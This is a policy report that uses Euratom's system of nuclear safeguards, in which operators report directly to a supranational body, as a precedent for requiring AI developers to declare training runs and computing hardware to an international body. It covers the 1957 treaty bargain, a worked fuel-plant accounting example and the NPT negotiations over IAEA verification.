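# Euratom safeguards as a precedent for AI developers reporting directly to an international body

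## What nuclear safeguards are and why Euratom's are unusual

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that an authority uses to check that nuclear material stays in its declared use. In most of the world, a company that holds uranium or plutonium reports to a national authority, and the state then declares the material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies safeguards agreements worldwide. In the European Union, the company sends its declaration directly to the European Commission, which carries out safeguards for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Six states founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, and every EU member now belongs to it.

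Nuclear safeguards usually rely on state-based reporting. Euratom uses direct reporting, in which the firm itself must send its declaration to a body above the state. The difference matters for AI policy because any rule requiring developers of large AI models to declare their training runs or computing hardware to an international body would have to specify whether the developer or its government makes the declaration. Euratom has more than sixty years of experience with direct reporting.

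### What the Commission checks

In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), available on EU Monitor, the Commission distinguishes safeguards, which are meant to prevent diversion of nuclear material, from safety and radiation protection, which shield people from ionising radiation. Physical security is also separate and uses measures such as guards and fences to prevent theft and sabotage. A plant could run for decades without harming a worker while its owner secretly diverted plutonium, and probably only safeguards would catch that.

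The law distinguishes two main kinds of material. Source material is chiefly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, none of which can make a bomb without further processing. Industry turns it into special fissile material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, while enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, slightly for power stations and much further for weapons. Civil stocks need to be counted because the civil and military routes share much of their equipment.

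In Euratom law, diversion means using nuclear material for something other than its declared purpose. Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The Commission must also see that firms keep to the supply rules and to any promises Euratom has made to outside countries or organisations. Pierre Mathijsen, a Euratom legal adviser writing in 1961, called this a "conformity-control" in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, because the Commission compares what a firm does with what the firm said it would do. IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a narrower target, the diversion of material to nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. On a plain reading, then, a firm that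 declared uranium for a power station and put it to some other peaceful use would have diverted it under Euratom's rules but not under the IAEA's. Checking each firm against its own declaration makes the scheme workable across very different plants, but it also means that all later checking depends on the first declaration.

### The bargain of 1957

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, along with the treaty that created the common market. Euratom's reporting duty arose from a dispute over which Western European countries might build nuclear weapons.

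The first worry was that West Germany might build nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised in 1954 that the country would not manufacture atomic weapons on its territory, but Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, points out that Adenauer had tied the promise to a doctrine that releases a state when circumstances change. French diplomats wanted a firmer guarantee. Segers, in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, quotes an April 1955 French foreign ministry note on the long-term interest of an association that would keep Germany from atomic efforts of its own. The suspicion had some basis. Franz Josef Strauss, who became German minister for atomic affairs that autumn, argued for free markets and bilateral deals with the United States, and according to Skogmar he admitted in private that a large part of the motive was to keep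 the weapons option open.

The Germans had reasons to distrust France as well. Segers describes a secret meeting of French ministers on 26 December 1954 at which the prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, divided the world into atomic powers and the rest, and wanted France to be an atomic power. The French atomic energy commission continued its military studies after his government fell. Deschamps recounts in *Euratom and France's military plans* that German negotiators feared France would cite military secrecy to avoid the supervision its partners had to accept. They asked for everything to be inspected, including military plants. In January 1957 Adenauer, who badly wanted the common market, agreed that Euratom's controls would not cover defence facilities. French officials could therefore see all of Germany's nuclear sector through Euratom, while German officials could see only the part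 of France's that France chose to call civil.

Outside pressure came from American diplomats, who used their country's control over nuclear fuel. Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues in January 1956 that the United States effectively held a monopoly on enrichment. In a *Telegram From the Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Germany*, Hoover (1955) offered to seek approval from Congress for supplies of atomic material if the Europeans set up a common institution with "sovereign responsibility and authority". A few weeks later, in a *Memorandum from John Foster Dulles to Dwight D. Eisenhower*, Secretary of State Dulles (1956) reasoned that a central body with powers of inspection would simplify control over military uses in all six countries and tie Germany more firmly to the West.

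In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for power and research programmes abroad. The United States Atomic Energy Commission (1956) listed the conditions in a report on how to encourage European integration: no enrichment above 20 per cent without special permission, no transfer to another country, reprocessing only at plants that the commission ran or chose, and access for Americans to check that nobody was diverting the fuel to military purposes. Jean Monnet, the French campaigner for European union, argued that Euratom should do the inspecting itself, although under American nuclear agreements the supplier sent its own inspectors. In the 1958 agreement the United States accepted Euratom's inspection of material it had exported, a concession that by Skogmar's account it never made to anyone else.

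The dispute over whether Euratom should have a strong central authority became a dispute over who would own the nuclear fuel. In the spring of 1956 the State Department told the six governments that Euratom needed authority over fuel as complete as an owner's. Skogmar finds that this was the only American wish on which cooperation depended. Five of the six governments were ready to go further and make Euratom the owner. Two State Department officials reported in a September 1956 memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1955-1957, volume IV*, that the five thought common ownership technically necessary for "airtight control". Strauss wanted German companies to own the material, the German government to control the companies through the federal states, and Euratom to conduct a general review. His design was close to state-based reporting, and it was not adopted despite having a powerful sponsor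 in the largest economy of the six.

Heads of government reached the compromise at a conference in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957. Euratom would own only the special fissile materials, as Deschamps notes in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, and Adenauer obtained a clause that let users consume them. Article 86 of the Treaty makes special fissile materials "the property of the Community", and Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds them an unlimited right to use them, subject to safeguards and a few other duties.

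Mathijsen asked what Euratom's ownership amounted to when everything an owner normally enjoys belonged to somebody else. It meant that a holder could not sell the material as its own, and that Euratom could reclaim it after an unauthorised transfer abroad. Mathijsen concluded that the right was essentially administrative. Firms' duty to report to Euratom does not come from this ownership. The Treaty also requires them to keep and produce records for ores and source material, which Euratom does not own, and Article 86 extends ownership only to material already subject to safeguards.

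Historians differ on how much the Americans mattered. Segers argues that the literature has neglected their influence on Bonn, and disagrees with scholars who play down the American part in European integration in the later 1950s. The record of the negotiations suggests that American influence was real but limited. American officials got a central authority with real control over fuel, but not inspection of French military plants. They did not press for inspection because the French parliament would probably have rejected a Treaty that included it. Uranium later turned out to be plentiful, some of the ownership and supply clauses had no practical effect, and the joint reactor programme with the United States went badly, but Skogmar writes that the safeguards worked.

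### Law that reaches the firm

Under an ordinary treaty, a state makes a promise to other states and, if it needs its companies to do something, usually passes a law requiring it. The IAEA's standard system follows this pattern. The state sets up its own system of accounting for nuclear material and uses it to report to the IAEA.

Euratom's members instead assigned regulatory, executive and judicial powers to common institutions. The parties recorded this in the preamble to the safeguards agreement that seven member states and Euratom concluded with the IAEA in April 1973, noting that these powers "may take effect directly within the legal systems of the Member States" (*Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands*, 1973). A body with such powers is supranational, meaning that its decisions bind people and firms inside a country without a further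 national law. Euratom's unusual reporting line depends on these powers, which are also why the same agreement could make Euratom, rather than each state, the source of the IAEA's information.

Chapter 7 of the Treaty, on safeguards, places duties directly on operators. Under Article 78, anyone "setting up or operating an installation" to produce, separate or otherwise use nuclear material, or to process irradiated fuel, must declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. In practice, these are its design, purpose, capacity and material flows. The duty applies to both private companies and public bodies, but the Commission may ask only for what it needs to do its job under Article 77. Article 78 also goes well beyond reporting by requiring operators to get the Commission's approval for the techniques they use to process irradiated material chemically, the step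 that can separate plutonium from spent fuel.

Article 79 requires the Commission to make operators keep and produce records that permit accounting for ores, source materials and special fissile materials. The requirement also covers source and special fissile materials in transport. The Commission sets out the details, including forms and deadlines, in a regulation approved by the Council, which is made up of member governments. Governments therefore have a collective say in what firms report, but each firm reports directly to the Commission without going through a national government.

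Under the same article, those who owe declarations and records "shall notify the authorities of the Member State concerned" of what they communicate to the Commission. This reverses the usual order, because the company reports to the Commission and tells its own government what it reported. The article gives the government no power to approve the contents first or hold them back. A government that wanted to understate its country's plutonium would need the operators to break the law by going along with it.

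Euratom's early years offer a rough comparison, which suggests that duties placed directly on firms took effect faster than those that relied on national legislation. Its 1959 radiation protection standards were directives, which left each of the six member states to pass the necessary rules. By June 1961, Mathijsen reported, only Germany had passed them, though four other members had sent drafts. Safeguards, which applied directly to firms, took effect in June 1959, and installations reported their stocks and movements to the Commission every month from then on. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a radiation code takes more drafting than a stock report and Mathijsen was on Euratom's staff.

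The Commission describes safeguards as an exclusive competence of Euratom and itself as the regulator. This affects even small questions, such as what counts as waste. Member states have a direct influence on that under the EU's radioactive waste directives but not under the safeguards rules, because classifying something as waste affects how closely the nuclear material in it is tracked from then on.

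Euratom still depends on national governments, because it has inspectors and can punish firms but has no police. If a company refuses to admit inspectors, the Commission can obtain an order from the President of the EU's Court of Justice, and national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. Direct reporting therefore works among governments that obey a common court even when it rules against one of their own companies.

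Some parts of the arrangement depend on the material. Uranium and plutonium can be weighed, and in 1956 most enriched fuel came from one supplier that could set terms. Other parts depend on the EU's legal order, which no worldwide organisation has. The question for the cases is which parts depend on neither, and whether an international body could use them to make AI developers account for their training runs and chips.

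## A fuel factory's declarations over one year

A nuclear fuel factory takes in enriched uranium, turns it into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods for power stations. If the factory is in the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out what its operator must declare, on which form and by what date. Article 79 of the Euratom Treaty calls for this detailed regulation, which came into force on 6 July 2025.

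This section uses an invented plant to illustrate the rules. The plant is in an EU country other than France and takes in 400,000 kilograms of uranium a year, all enriched to 4 per cent. Its operator counts the stock every 20 June. A real plant would handle several enrichments at once, but its operator would send the same reports in the same order.

| Deadline | What the operator sends | Article |
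|---|---|---|
| As soon as it has fixed the main design options | Preliminary design declaration | 3 |
| 200 days before the first uranium arrives | Complete basic technical characteristics | 4 |
| 15 November | Programme of activities for the next year | 7 |
| 15 days after the end of each month | Inventory change report | 14 |
| 8 working days before packing | Notice of an export | 23 |
| Without delay | Special report of a possible loss | 16, 17 |
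| 40 days before a stocktaking | Programme for the stocktaking | 7 |
| 30 days after a stocktaking | Physical inventory listing and material balance report | 15 |

### Before the first uranium arrives

The operator's duties begin while the plant is still being designed. Once the company has fixed the main design options, it must send a preliminary declaration to the Commission and to the government of the country where it plans to build. It must then send details of the owner, site, purpose and capacity as they become available, and at the latest when it first applies for a construction licence. The company may also send drawings of how uranium will move through the building. Regulators call this approach safeguards-by-design. Moving a weighing point or making room for a camera costs much less during design than after construction.

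Only larger installations have to declare this early. The European Commission's Regulation separates large from small with a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material that would be more useful in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

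Enrichment is written here as a fraction, so 4 per cent is 0.04. The invented plant's books will show 54,700 kilograms of uranium at the end of its year, or 54,700 × 0.04² = 87.5 effective kilograms. The same weight of natural uranium would count as about 5.5 effective kilograms, because its multiplier is 0.0001. A site that holds more than one effective kilogram has the full set of duties, and a plant using 4 per cent uranium reaches that threshold at 625 kilograms.

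The complete declaration of basic technical characteristics is due at least 200 days before the first consignment. For a fuel plant, it is a questionnaire with 40 numbered questions. The first few cover names, addresses and maps. Later ones cover the process in detail, including how much uranium stays in the pipework during normal running, how staff make sure that a vessel is empty, and how often they recalibrate each instrument. The operator can answer "not applicable" if it briefly explains why.

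To answer one question, the operator must combine all its measurement errors into an overall limit of error for its accounts. It therefore has to state, before it has handled any uranium, how large a discrepancy its instruments could produce. That makes it harder for the firm to blame a suspicious gap in its books on poor scales afterwards.

If the first uranium is due on 1 September, the complete declaration must reach the Commission by mid-February. Inspectors then have six months to send their first observations or ask for more information, and the operator normally has 30 days to answer. An operator that files on the last permitted day might hear from the inspectors in mid-August and still be writing its reply when the uranium arrives. The Regulation does not require this exchange to finish before the delivery, which is one reason for having an earlier, preliminary declaration.

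The Commission uses the declaration to write rules for that one plant, called the particular safeguard provisions. It issues them as a decision addressed to the operator, and must first consult the operator and its government. The decision divides the plant into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure the stock and every transfer in or out. The decision also sets where measurements are taken, how the operator keeps its records and how often it carries out stocktaking, and it lists the essential equipment. It covers seals and cameras too, on terms agreed with the operator.

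This two-level design lets one regulation cover a reactor, a uranium mine and a fuel factory without becoming vague, but it leaves the Commission with a lot of drafting. The Regulation's preamble commits the Commission only to "strive" to adopt each plant's provisions before operations start, and stresses the need to keep them current. The Regulation also gives the member state, but not the operator, an express right to request a revision.

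If the operator later wants to change the plant's layout in a way that affects access to the uranium, it must tell the Commission as soon as it decides to, and at least 20 days before work begins. It can report most smaller changes up to 30 days after the work ends.

Few companies have yet been through the early design stage. One is newcleo, a Paris-based developer of small reactors cooled by molten lead, which started the process in December 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Newcleo's SMR progresses in France*. The news site IO+ gives 2031 as the target date for newcleo's first reactor in France. Newcleo (2026) said in a press release that it expected to apply for French authorisation of the reactor and a fuel factory before the end of 2027, and that the applications would report its progress on Euratom safeguards. It therefore began the safeguards process perhaps two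 years before its licence application and some five years before the reactor could run. The company called the submission a significant step towards a French licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review*. A developer can apparently see some advantage in early disclosure, although a company's own publicity is weak evidence, and these statements do not include the cost of the work.

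### Reports during the year

By 15 November, the operator sends the Commission an outline of the coming year's planned production campaigns, expected deliveries and provisional stocktaking dates. The Commission uses this outline to plan its inspections, so the operator must report any change without delay.

Once uranium is on site, the operator's most frequent duty is to file an inventory change report. It covers everything that entered, left or changed in a material balance area during one month, and it is due within 15 days of the month's end. If nothing moved, the operator still has to file a report that carries the old balance forward, so the Commission doesn't have to guess whether a missing report means that nothing moved.

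The new form has 47 fields. If the plant sent eight fuel assemblies to a power station in another EU country, the line for that shipment would carry the code SD, for a transfer inside the EU, and the letter L, for low-enriched uranium. Other codes would identify the customer and describe the material as fresh fuel in assemblies. The line would then give the weight of the uranium and of the uranium-235 in it, for example 3,700,000 grams and 148,000 grams. The operator must also state whether it measured or estimated the weight, and whether a supplier country has attached conditions to the uranium. The form has more than thirty codes for what can happen to material, from blending to accidental loss.

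The European Commission has made it hard to change these accounts unnoticed. Each line carries a hash code, a short value computed from the line's contents, so altering the contents would produce a mismatch. An operator that finds a mistake sends a deletion identifying the old line and adds a corrected line with the date of the correction, rather than overwriting the original. If the Commission asks an operator to explain any report, the operator normally has three weeks to respond.

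The customer reports the same eight assemblies as a receipt, using the fuel plant's batch name, and enters any difference between the two firms' measurements under a separate code. Both reports go to the Commission, which can compare them even though the firms are in different countries. To hide missing uranium behind a false shipment, a fuel plant would therefore need a customer willing to report a false receipt. Separate national authorities would have to exchange records before they could make the same comparison. This may well be the largest practical advantage of having every firm report to one body.

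Other businesses must also keep records. A haulier may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt, and the parties must keep those records for at least five years. Brokers must keep the details of each supply contract for at least five years after it expires. The plant must keep its own records for as long as the material is there and normally for another five years.

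The operator must report some movements to the Commission in advance. This applies if it exports more than one effective kilogram from the EU, whether in one consignment or in several to the same country over twelve months. The same applies to shipments between France, the EU's only nuclear-weapon state, and any other member. The notice must arrive at least eight working days before packing. It includes the place where the operator will prepare the material and the last date on which it can still be identified, so an inspector who wants to check the shipment knows where to be and by when. For imports, the notice must arrive at least five working days before unpacking.

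Some supplier countries limit where their uranium can go next. If a transfer needs such a country's consent, it may not take place until the Commission confirms that the country has given it. This is one of the few times in the year when a firm must wait for the Commission's answer before acting, and for most of its ordinary business it only has to report.

The operator must also send a special report as soon as it becomes aware of an unusual event that has caused, or might have caused, a loss or gain of material. If staff at the invented plant cannot find a drum of powder in February, the operator must report what it knows without waiting to see whether the drum turns up. It includes the weight of the uranium and how it calculated that weight, then completes the report after the investigation. The duty also covers an unexpected change in containment, such as a hole in a storeroom wall through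 which someone could remove material, even if nothing is missing. The weakness is that the operator has to recognise the event and admit it.

### The missing 60 kilograms

The operator must count its entire stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. For a stocktaking on 20 June, it sends the Commission a work programme by 11 May. Staff then record what is in the plant at midnight on the day. The operator files two inventory change reports for June, one up to the count and one after it, to keep later movements out of the result. By 20 July it must send the physical inventory listing, which shows every batch staff found, and the material balance report, which compares that stock with the books.

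The invented plant's balance looks like this:

| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the last count | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Receipts | +400,000 | +16,000 |
| Shipments | −395,000 | −15,800 |
| Measured waste | −300 | −12 |
| Closing stock in the books | 54,700 | 2,188 |
| Stock found | 54,640 | 2,185.6 |
| Material unaccounted for | −60 | −2.4 |

Material unaccounted for is the stock found minus the stock in the books, so a shortage appears as a negative number. The operator reports it in grams, as −60,000, then adjusts its books to match what staff found, so the next year opens with 54,640 kilograms.

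Sixty kilograms of uranium can go missing without any theft. Powder settles in ducts and filters, scrap varies in composition, and every weighing has some error. If the scale for incoming uranium reads just 0.015 per cent too high, it adds 60 kilograms to the year's recorded receipts, enough to explain the entire gap.

The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to be able to close its balance with a standard deviation of about 0.3 per cent of the year's throughput or the stock, whichever is larger. For this plant that is 0.003 × 400,000 = 1,200 kilograms of uranium, which contain 48 kilograms of uranium-235. The gap of 2.4 kilograms is a twentieth of that. The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Someone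 who took 2.4 kilograms a year would need about 31 years to collect that much, and would still have to enrich it.

Suppose inspectors set an alarm that would go off falsely in only 5 per cent of years when no material was taken. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 79 kilograms of uranium-235. If someone removed exactly one significant quantity, 75 kilograms, the measured gap would on average be just below that threshold, so the alarm would go off slightly less than half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, someone would have to take 3.29 standard deviations, or about 158 kilograms, which is more than two significant quantities.

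A plant with half the measurement error could set its alarm at about 39 kilograms and would detect the removal of 75 kilograms about 93 per cent of the time. That is why so much of the questionnaire concerns scales, sampling and calibration. More frequent counts could also help, because less uranium would pass through the plant between them, but each count is likely to disrupt production.

This arithmetic assumes that the operator's entries are honest. An operator that had removed 60 kilograms of uranium could declare 360 kilograms of waste instead of 300, and the books would match the stock exactly. A false label on a sealed drum would hide the removal just as well. A balance with no gap can therefore be more suspicious than one with a small gap, because real measurements rarely agree to the gram.

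Only someone who can examine the material independently can find this kind of fraud. During a visit, European Commission inspectors can ask for an electronic list of every item in the plant. The Commission's new format for that list includes a code for whether physical access to each item is easy, difficult or impossible, and the operator has to justify either of the last two. Inspectors can then choose items to weigh or measure themselves, and they rely on seals and cameras between visits. They can also see the operator's records of how it investigated earlier discrepancies. The declarations make this work manageable because an inspector with a complete list can test a sample of the items.

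The method also relies on the fact that uranium does not disappear. The amount that went into a fuel plant must equal the amount that came out plus the amount still there. An AI regulator could not check training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in this way because computation leaves no stock to count. An international body could count chips much as Euratom counts fuel assemblies, but the count would not show what the chips had computed.

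### Smaller holders, foreign owners and costs

A hospital with a little depleted uranium in its shielding does not need the same reporting rules as a fuel factory. Under Article 22, an operator can ask to send inventory change reports once a year instead of every month. This option is open to holders of small quantities that stay unchanged for long periods, and to firms that use natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium only for non-nuclear purposes. It also covers gram quantities of fissile material in measuring instruments and plutonium made up mostly of the isotope plutonium-238. If the inventory changes during the year, the operator must report the change by the normal deadline, 15 days after the end of the month.

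The fuel plant could not use a derogation for its production lines. A derogation applies only to a whole material balance area, and the operator must keep the material there separate from any that does not qualify. Without these rules, a firm could move uranium from a closely monitored stock into a lightly monitored one.

Article 37 allows a limited form of state-based reporting. A national authority may ask the Commission to let it group a number of small holders and take responsibility for their declarations, which saves the Commission from dealing separately with every laboratory that owns a few samples. The group's combined stock may not exceed one effective kilogram. The authority must make sure that every holder counts its stock on the same date, and the listing that goes to the Commission must still identify what each holder has. Euratom therefore lets the state report on firms' behalf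 where the amounts are least dangerous, but still requires the details for each firm.

If a firm outside the EU controls the plant, Article 41 of the European Commission's rules places every duty on the plant's local management. Those managers cannot avoid a duty by saying that a head office abroad keeps the books, and the Commission does not need a foreign court to reach that office. The rule works because a fuel plant needs people and uranium in a particular place. It would be much less useful against a company that could do the same work from somewhere else.

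Operators pay for most of this themselves, including keeping accounts, filing reports and counting stock. The Commission reimburses only special services, which are extra tasks that it requests or that the particular safeguard provisions set out. The operator and the Commission must sign an agreement on the costs before the work begins, and the operator may not make a profit.

The reports contain details useful to competitors, such as customers, delivery dates and the composition of fuel. Article 40 puts this information under the Commission's security rules, including those for classified documents, and under the preamble the Commission should make every effort to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The Commission may still pass data to the IAEA. Some of the most sensitive detail need not routinely leave the plant, because inspectors can read the original operating records there.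 The Commission must give reasons if it wants copies, and the operator can then ask for special arrangements for sending them.

### From the 2005 rules to the new ones

Most of this routine is older than the 2025 Regulation, which replaced a version from 2005 and kept its monthly report and yearly balance with little change. EUmonitor's *Regulation 2005/302* attributes the 2005 revision to EU enlargement and to developments in nuclear and information technology.

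The Commission finished an evaluation of the 2005 rules in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023), 85 operators and 23 national authorities from 26 of the EU's 27 member states took part. The evaluation found that the rules had worked but had gradually become less effective as the industry and its technology changed. For instance, the rules had no suitable questionnaire for a deep underground repository for spent fuel, or for the plants that will seal the fuel in canisters beforehand. Some definitions of waste did not match those in other EU laws. Holders of small amounts of nuclear material carried a heavier burden than those amounts justified.

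The Commission reached this fairly favourable verdict about its own system, and it reported that participants generally agreed. Operators had every reason to complain if the rules were unworkable, so their broad agreement is some evidence that the burden is manageable. It is much weaker evidence that the system would catch a diversion, because an operator's survey answer cannot establish that. The Commission described the benefits as significant but intangible, because the aim is to prevent events that are very unlikely and potentially very serious.

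The European Commission (2025) said the new rules include lighter duties for small users, earlier design information from complex plants, templates for new types of installation and more electronic reporting. National regulators in Finland and Belgium had already tried the early design stage, and the new rules drew on their experience.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed that firms notify it when they transferred certain nuclear equipment, technology and non-nuclear material covered by agreements with supplier countries. It drafted a separate article and form for these notifications, but the Regulation it adopted in May 2025, after the Council's approval in February, contains neither. According to its preamble, the Regulation covers only nuclear material. Euratom therefore keeps detailed accounts of uranium but not of the machines that process it. This matters to anyone citing Euratom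 as a model for declaring computing hardware, because chips resemble the machines at least as much as they resemble the uranium.

The new rules are also taking effect slowly. The new questionnaires for describing an installation have applied since 16 December 2025, but operators will keep using the 2005 forms for their monthly reports, stock listings and balances until 16 October 2028, more than six years after the evaluation and 23 years after the previous regulation. The Commission must review the new Regulation within ten years. That pace works for a fuel plant because its process changes little from decade to decade, but rules for declaring AI training runs would be out of date long before the first review.

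The Euratom system covered 29 mines and about 140 installations in the 1960s, and now covers around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders. The Commission checks about 9,000 accounting declarations a year, or roughly 13 per installation. That is close to the total from twelve monthly reports and one yearly balance, although large sites with several material balance areas send more and small holders send fewer.

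The cost of all this is harder to establish. In its 2023 proposal, the European Commission named the EU budget line that pays for safeguards and said the existing allocation would cover the new rules, but it gave no amount. It also did not carry out an impact assessment, which would normally estimate a new law's cost to firms, because it considered the subject sensitive and the provisions highly technical. It expected electronic reporting and the lighter regime for small holders to reduce operators' paperwork, but did not estimate by how much.

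## How the Commission shares operators' reports with the IAEA

Commission staff check operators' accounts, enter them in central records and send monthly reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors test some of the figures with their own measurements. This arrangement resulted from a long dispute over whether a group of allied countries could credibly inspect itself. It covers the EU countries without nuclear weapons, and France has a separate agreement.

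### The case against self-inspection

Euratom and the IAEA had no formal relationship until the Non-Proliferation Treaty required one, according to Shaker (2016), an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the treaty negotiations. In 1958 the United States and Euratom agreed to consult about the IAEA taking over safeguards on American-supplied fuel once the agency had a working system, but Euratom was slow to act on this. Its inspectors had started work before the IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules in January 1961, and it was attached to its own system. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, resented Euratom's special treatment. According to Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Cole complained that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

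Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and would accept inspections to verify the promise. Five of Euratom's six members, all but France, were in this position. The first American draft of the treaty, in August 1965, called for IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", and everyone understood "equivalent" to mean Euratom. Bunn, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that the provision was tentative and vague, written when the United States could not get its allies to agree.

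Soviet diplomats called Euratom safeguards self-monitoring. They argued that Euratom was a closed club whose members all belonged to NATO, and that its treaty did not specifically prohibit the military use of nuclear energy. The second point had some merit. A firm's declared use did not have to be peaceful, so Euratom could in principle confirm that a firm had kept to its declaration without ruling out use in weapons.

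The Soviet government's main worry was West Germany, as the head of its delegation to the IAEA told Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in September 1966. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) describes the dispute over safeguards from inside the Soviet delegation. By December Seaborg believed that Moscow would accept compulsory safeguards if there were no inspections inside the Soviet Union and no mention of Euratom as the IAEA's equal. The Soviets were demanding outside inspection of German reactors while refusing any inspection of their own civil plants.

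American officials came to share part of the objection. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Johnson in December 1966 that Euratom's procedures were promising but that the Soviets would never accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he had no doubt about Euratom's safeguards, but that the problem was how to convince 120 other countries, some of which might form "families" of their own and refuse outside inspectors. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, warned of a future "Sovatom" and "Arabatom". This argument applied even if Euratom did its job well, because a concession to a competent regional inspectorate would have been hard to deny to an incompetent or dishonest one.

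Japan objected for a different reason, which was that it had a large nuclear industry but no regional body to protect it. In May 1968 its representative told a United Nations committee that countries under regional safeguards should face international safeguards of identical standards. An Australian government paper, *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee*, also called for uniform and non-discriminatory rules. It recommended supporting Japan's view that every state, or group of states, should sign a similar agreement under which the IAEA would verify the party's own safeguards system, so Japan was prepared to accept Euratom's privileges if it could have them too.

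### The case against being inspected twice

The Euratom governments replied that inspectors were already checking their companies and doing it well. They said a second set of inspectors would take up more time, and they feared it would let competitors see inside their plants. Francis Perrin, the head of the French atomic energy commission, told Seaborg in November 1964 that France opposed IAEA safeguards because the inspectors could come from any country, "like Russia". West Germany and Italy had the same fear. Their firms also competed with American and British companies, which the treaty would not subject to inspection. Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official, notes in the history *Nuclear Safeguards* that countries without nuclear weapons wanted these rivals inspected too, so that firms would compete on equal terms.

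France complicated the matter further because the treaty would exempt it as a nuclear-weapon state. If Euratom gave up its own system, France's civil plants might escape international control altogether. Some plants were also joint projects between France and its partners. The German government, for its part, valued Euratom as a symbol of Germany's place in Western Europe and resented being singled out for suspicion.

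Some of the resistance was probably to the treaty itself. Bunn writes that Germany and Italy also doubted whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday, and Timerbaev came to believe that opponents were using the safeguards dispute to hold up the whole negotiation. Bunn and Timerbaev negotiated for opposing sides, so their agreement carries some weight, although both had reasons to be impatient with the West German government.

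### A treaty clause that does not name Euratom

Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who would periodically check the books. Some Euratom experts were interested and others were opposed. The idea didn't settle the hardest question, which was whether the IAEA would review Euratom's records or physically check the nuclear material itself.

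In March 1967 the United States proposed a transition period of three years for Euratom and the IAEA to agree on how to verify Euratom's system. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. Critics called this the guillotine clause. It would have weakened Euratom's position, because the IAEA could have waited for the deadline. The West German government rejected it, though its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable. Meanwhile, Hughes (1967) reported to the acting secretary of state that April, in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, that the Soviets wanted the article to mention only the IAEA.

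The solution came from informal talks between junior members of the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva. Timerbaev suggested that countries might conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let the Euratom countries negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to change its position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. In October, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Schaetzel, 1967), an American note to Euratom, recommended the "Soviet" draft because it would allow the Euratom countries to negotiate collectively.

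The five governments set conditions, and Douglas-Scott (1967) sent the text from Brussels to the Australian government that November in *Memorandum from Douglas-Scott to Department of External Affairs*. The governments said that safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to facilities, and that Euratom and the IAEA should conclude an agreement under which the IAEA verified Euratom's safeguards. They also said that nuclear supplies should continue during the negotiations and that no time limit should weaken Euratom's position.

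The United States and the Soviet Union presented the agreed article on 18 January 1968. It named the IAEA as the only safeguards body, as the Soviets wanted, but Euratom had the right to negotiate what IAEA verification would mean.

Both sides had bargaining power. The five governments signed the treaty but announced that they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory safeguards agreement. Delaying ratification also spared them the treaty's deadlines for concluding one. Bunn thinks this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom when the IAEA wrote its standard rules for treaty members. But the treaty barred its parties from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the required safeguards covered that material. European reactors ran on American fuel, and Shaker suggests that private American assurances about supply might have lapsed if the talks had failed.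 Several other countries delayed ratification or their own safeguards negotiations until they could see what Euratom obtained.

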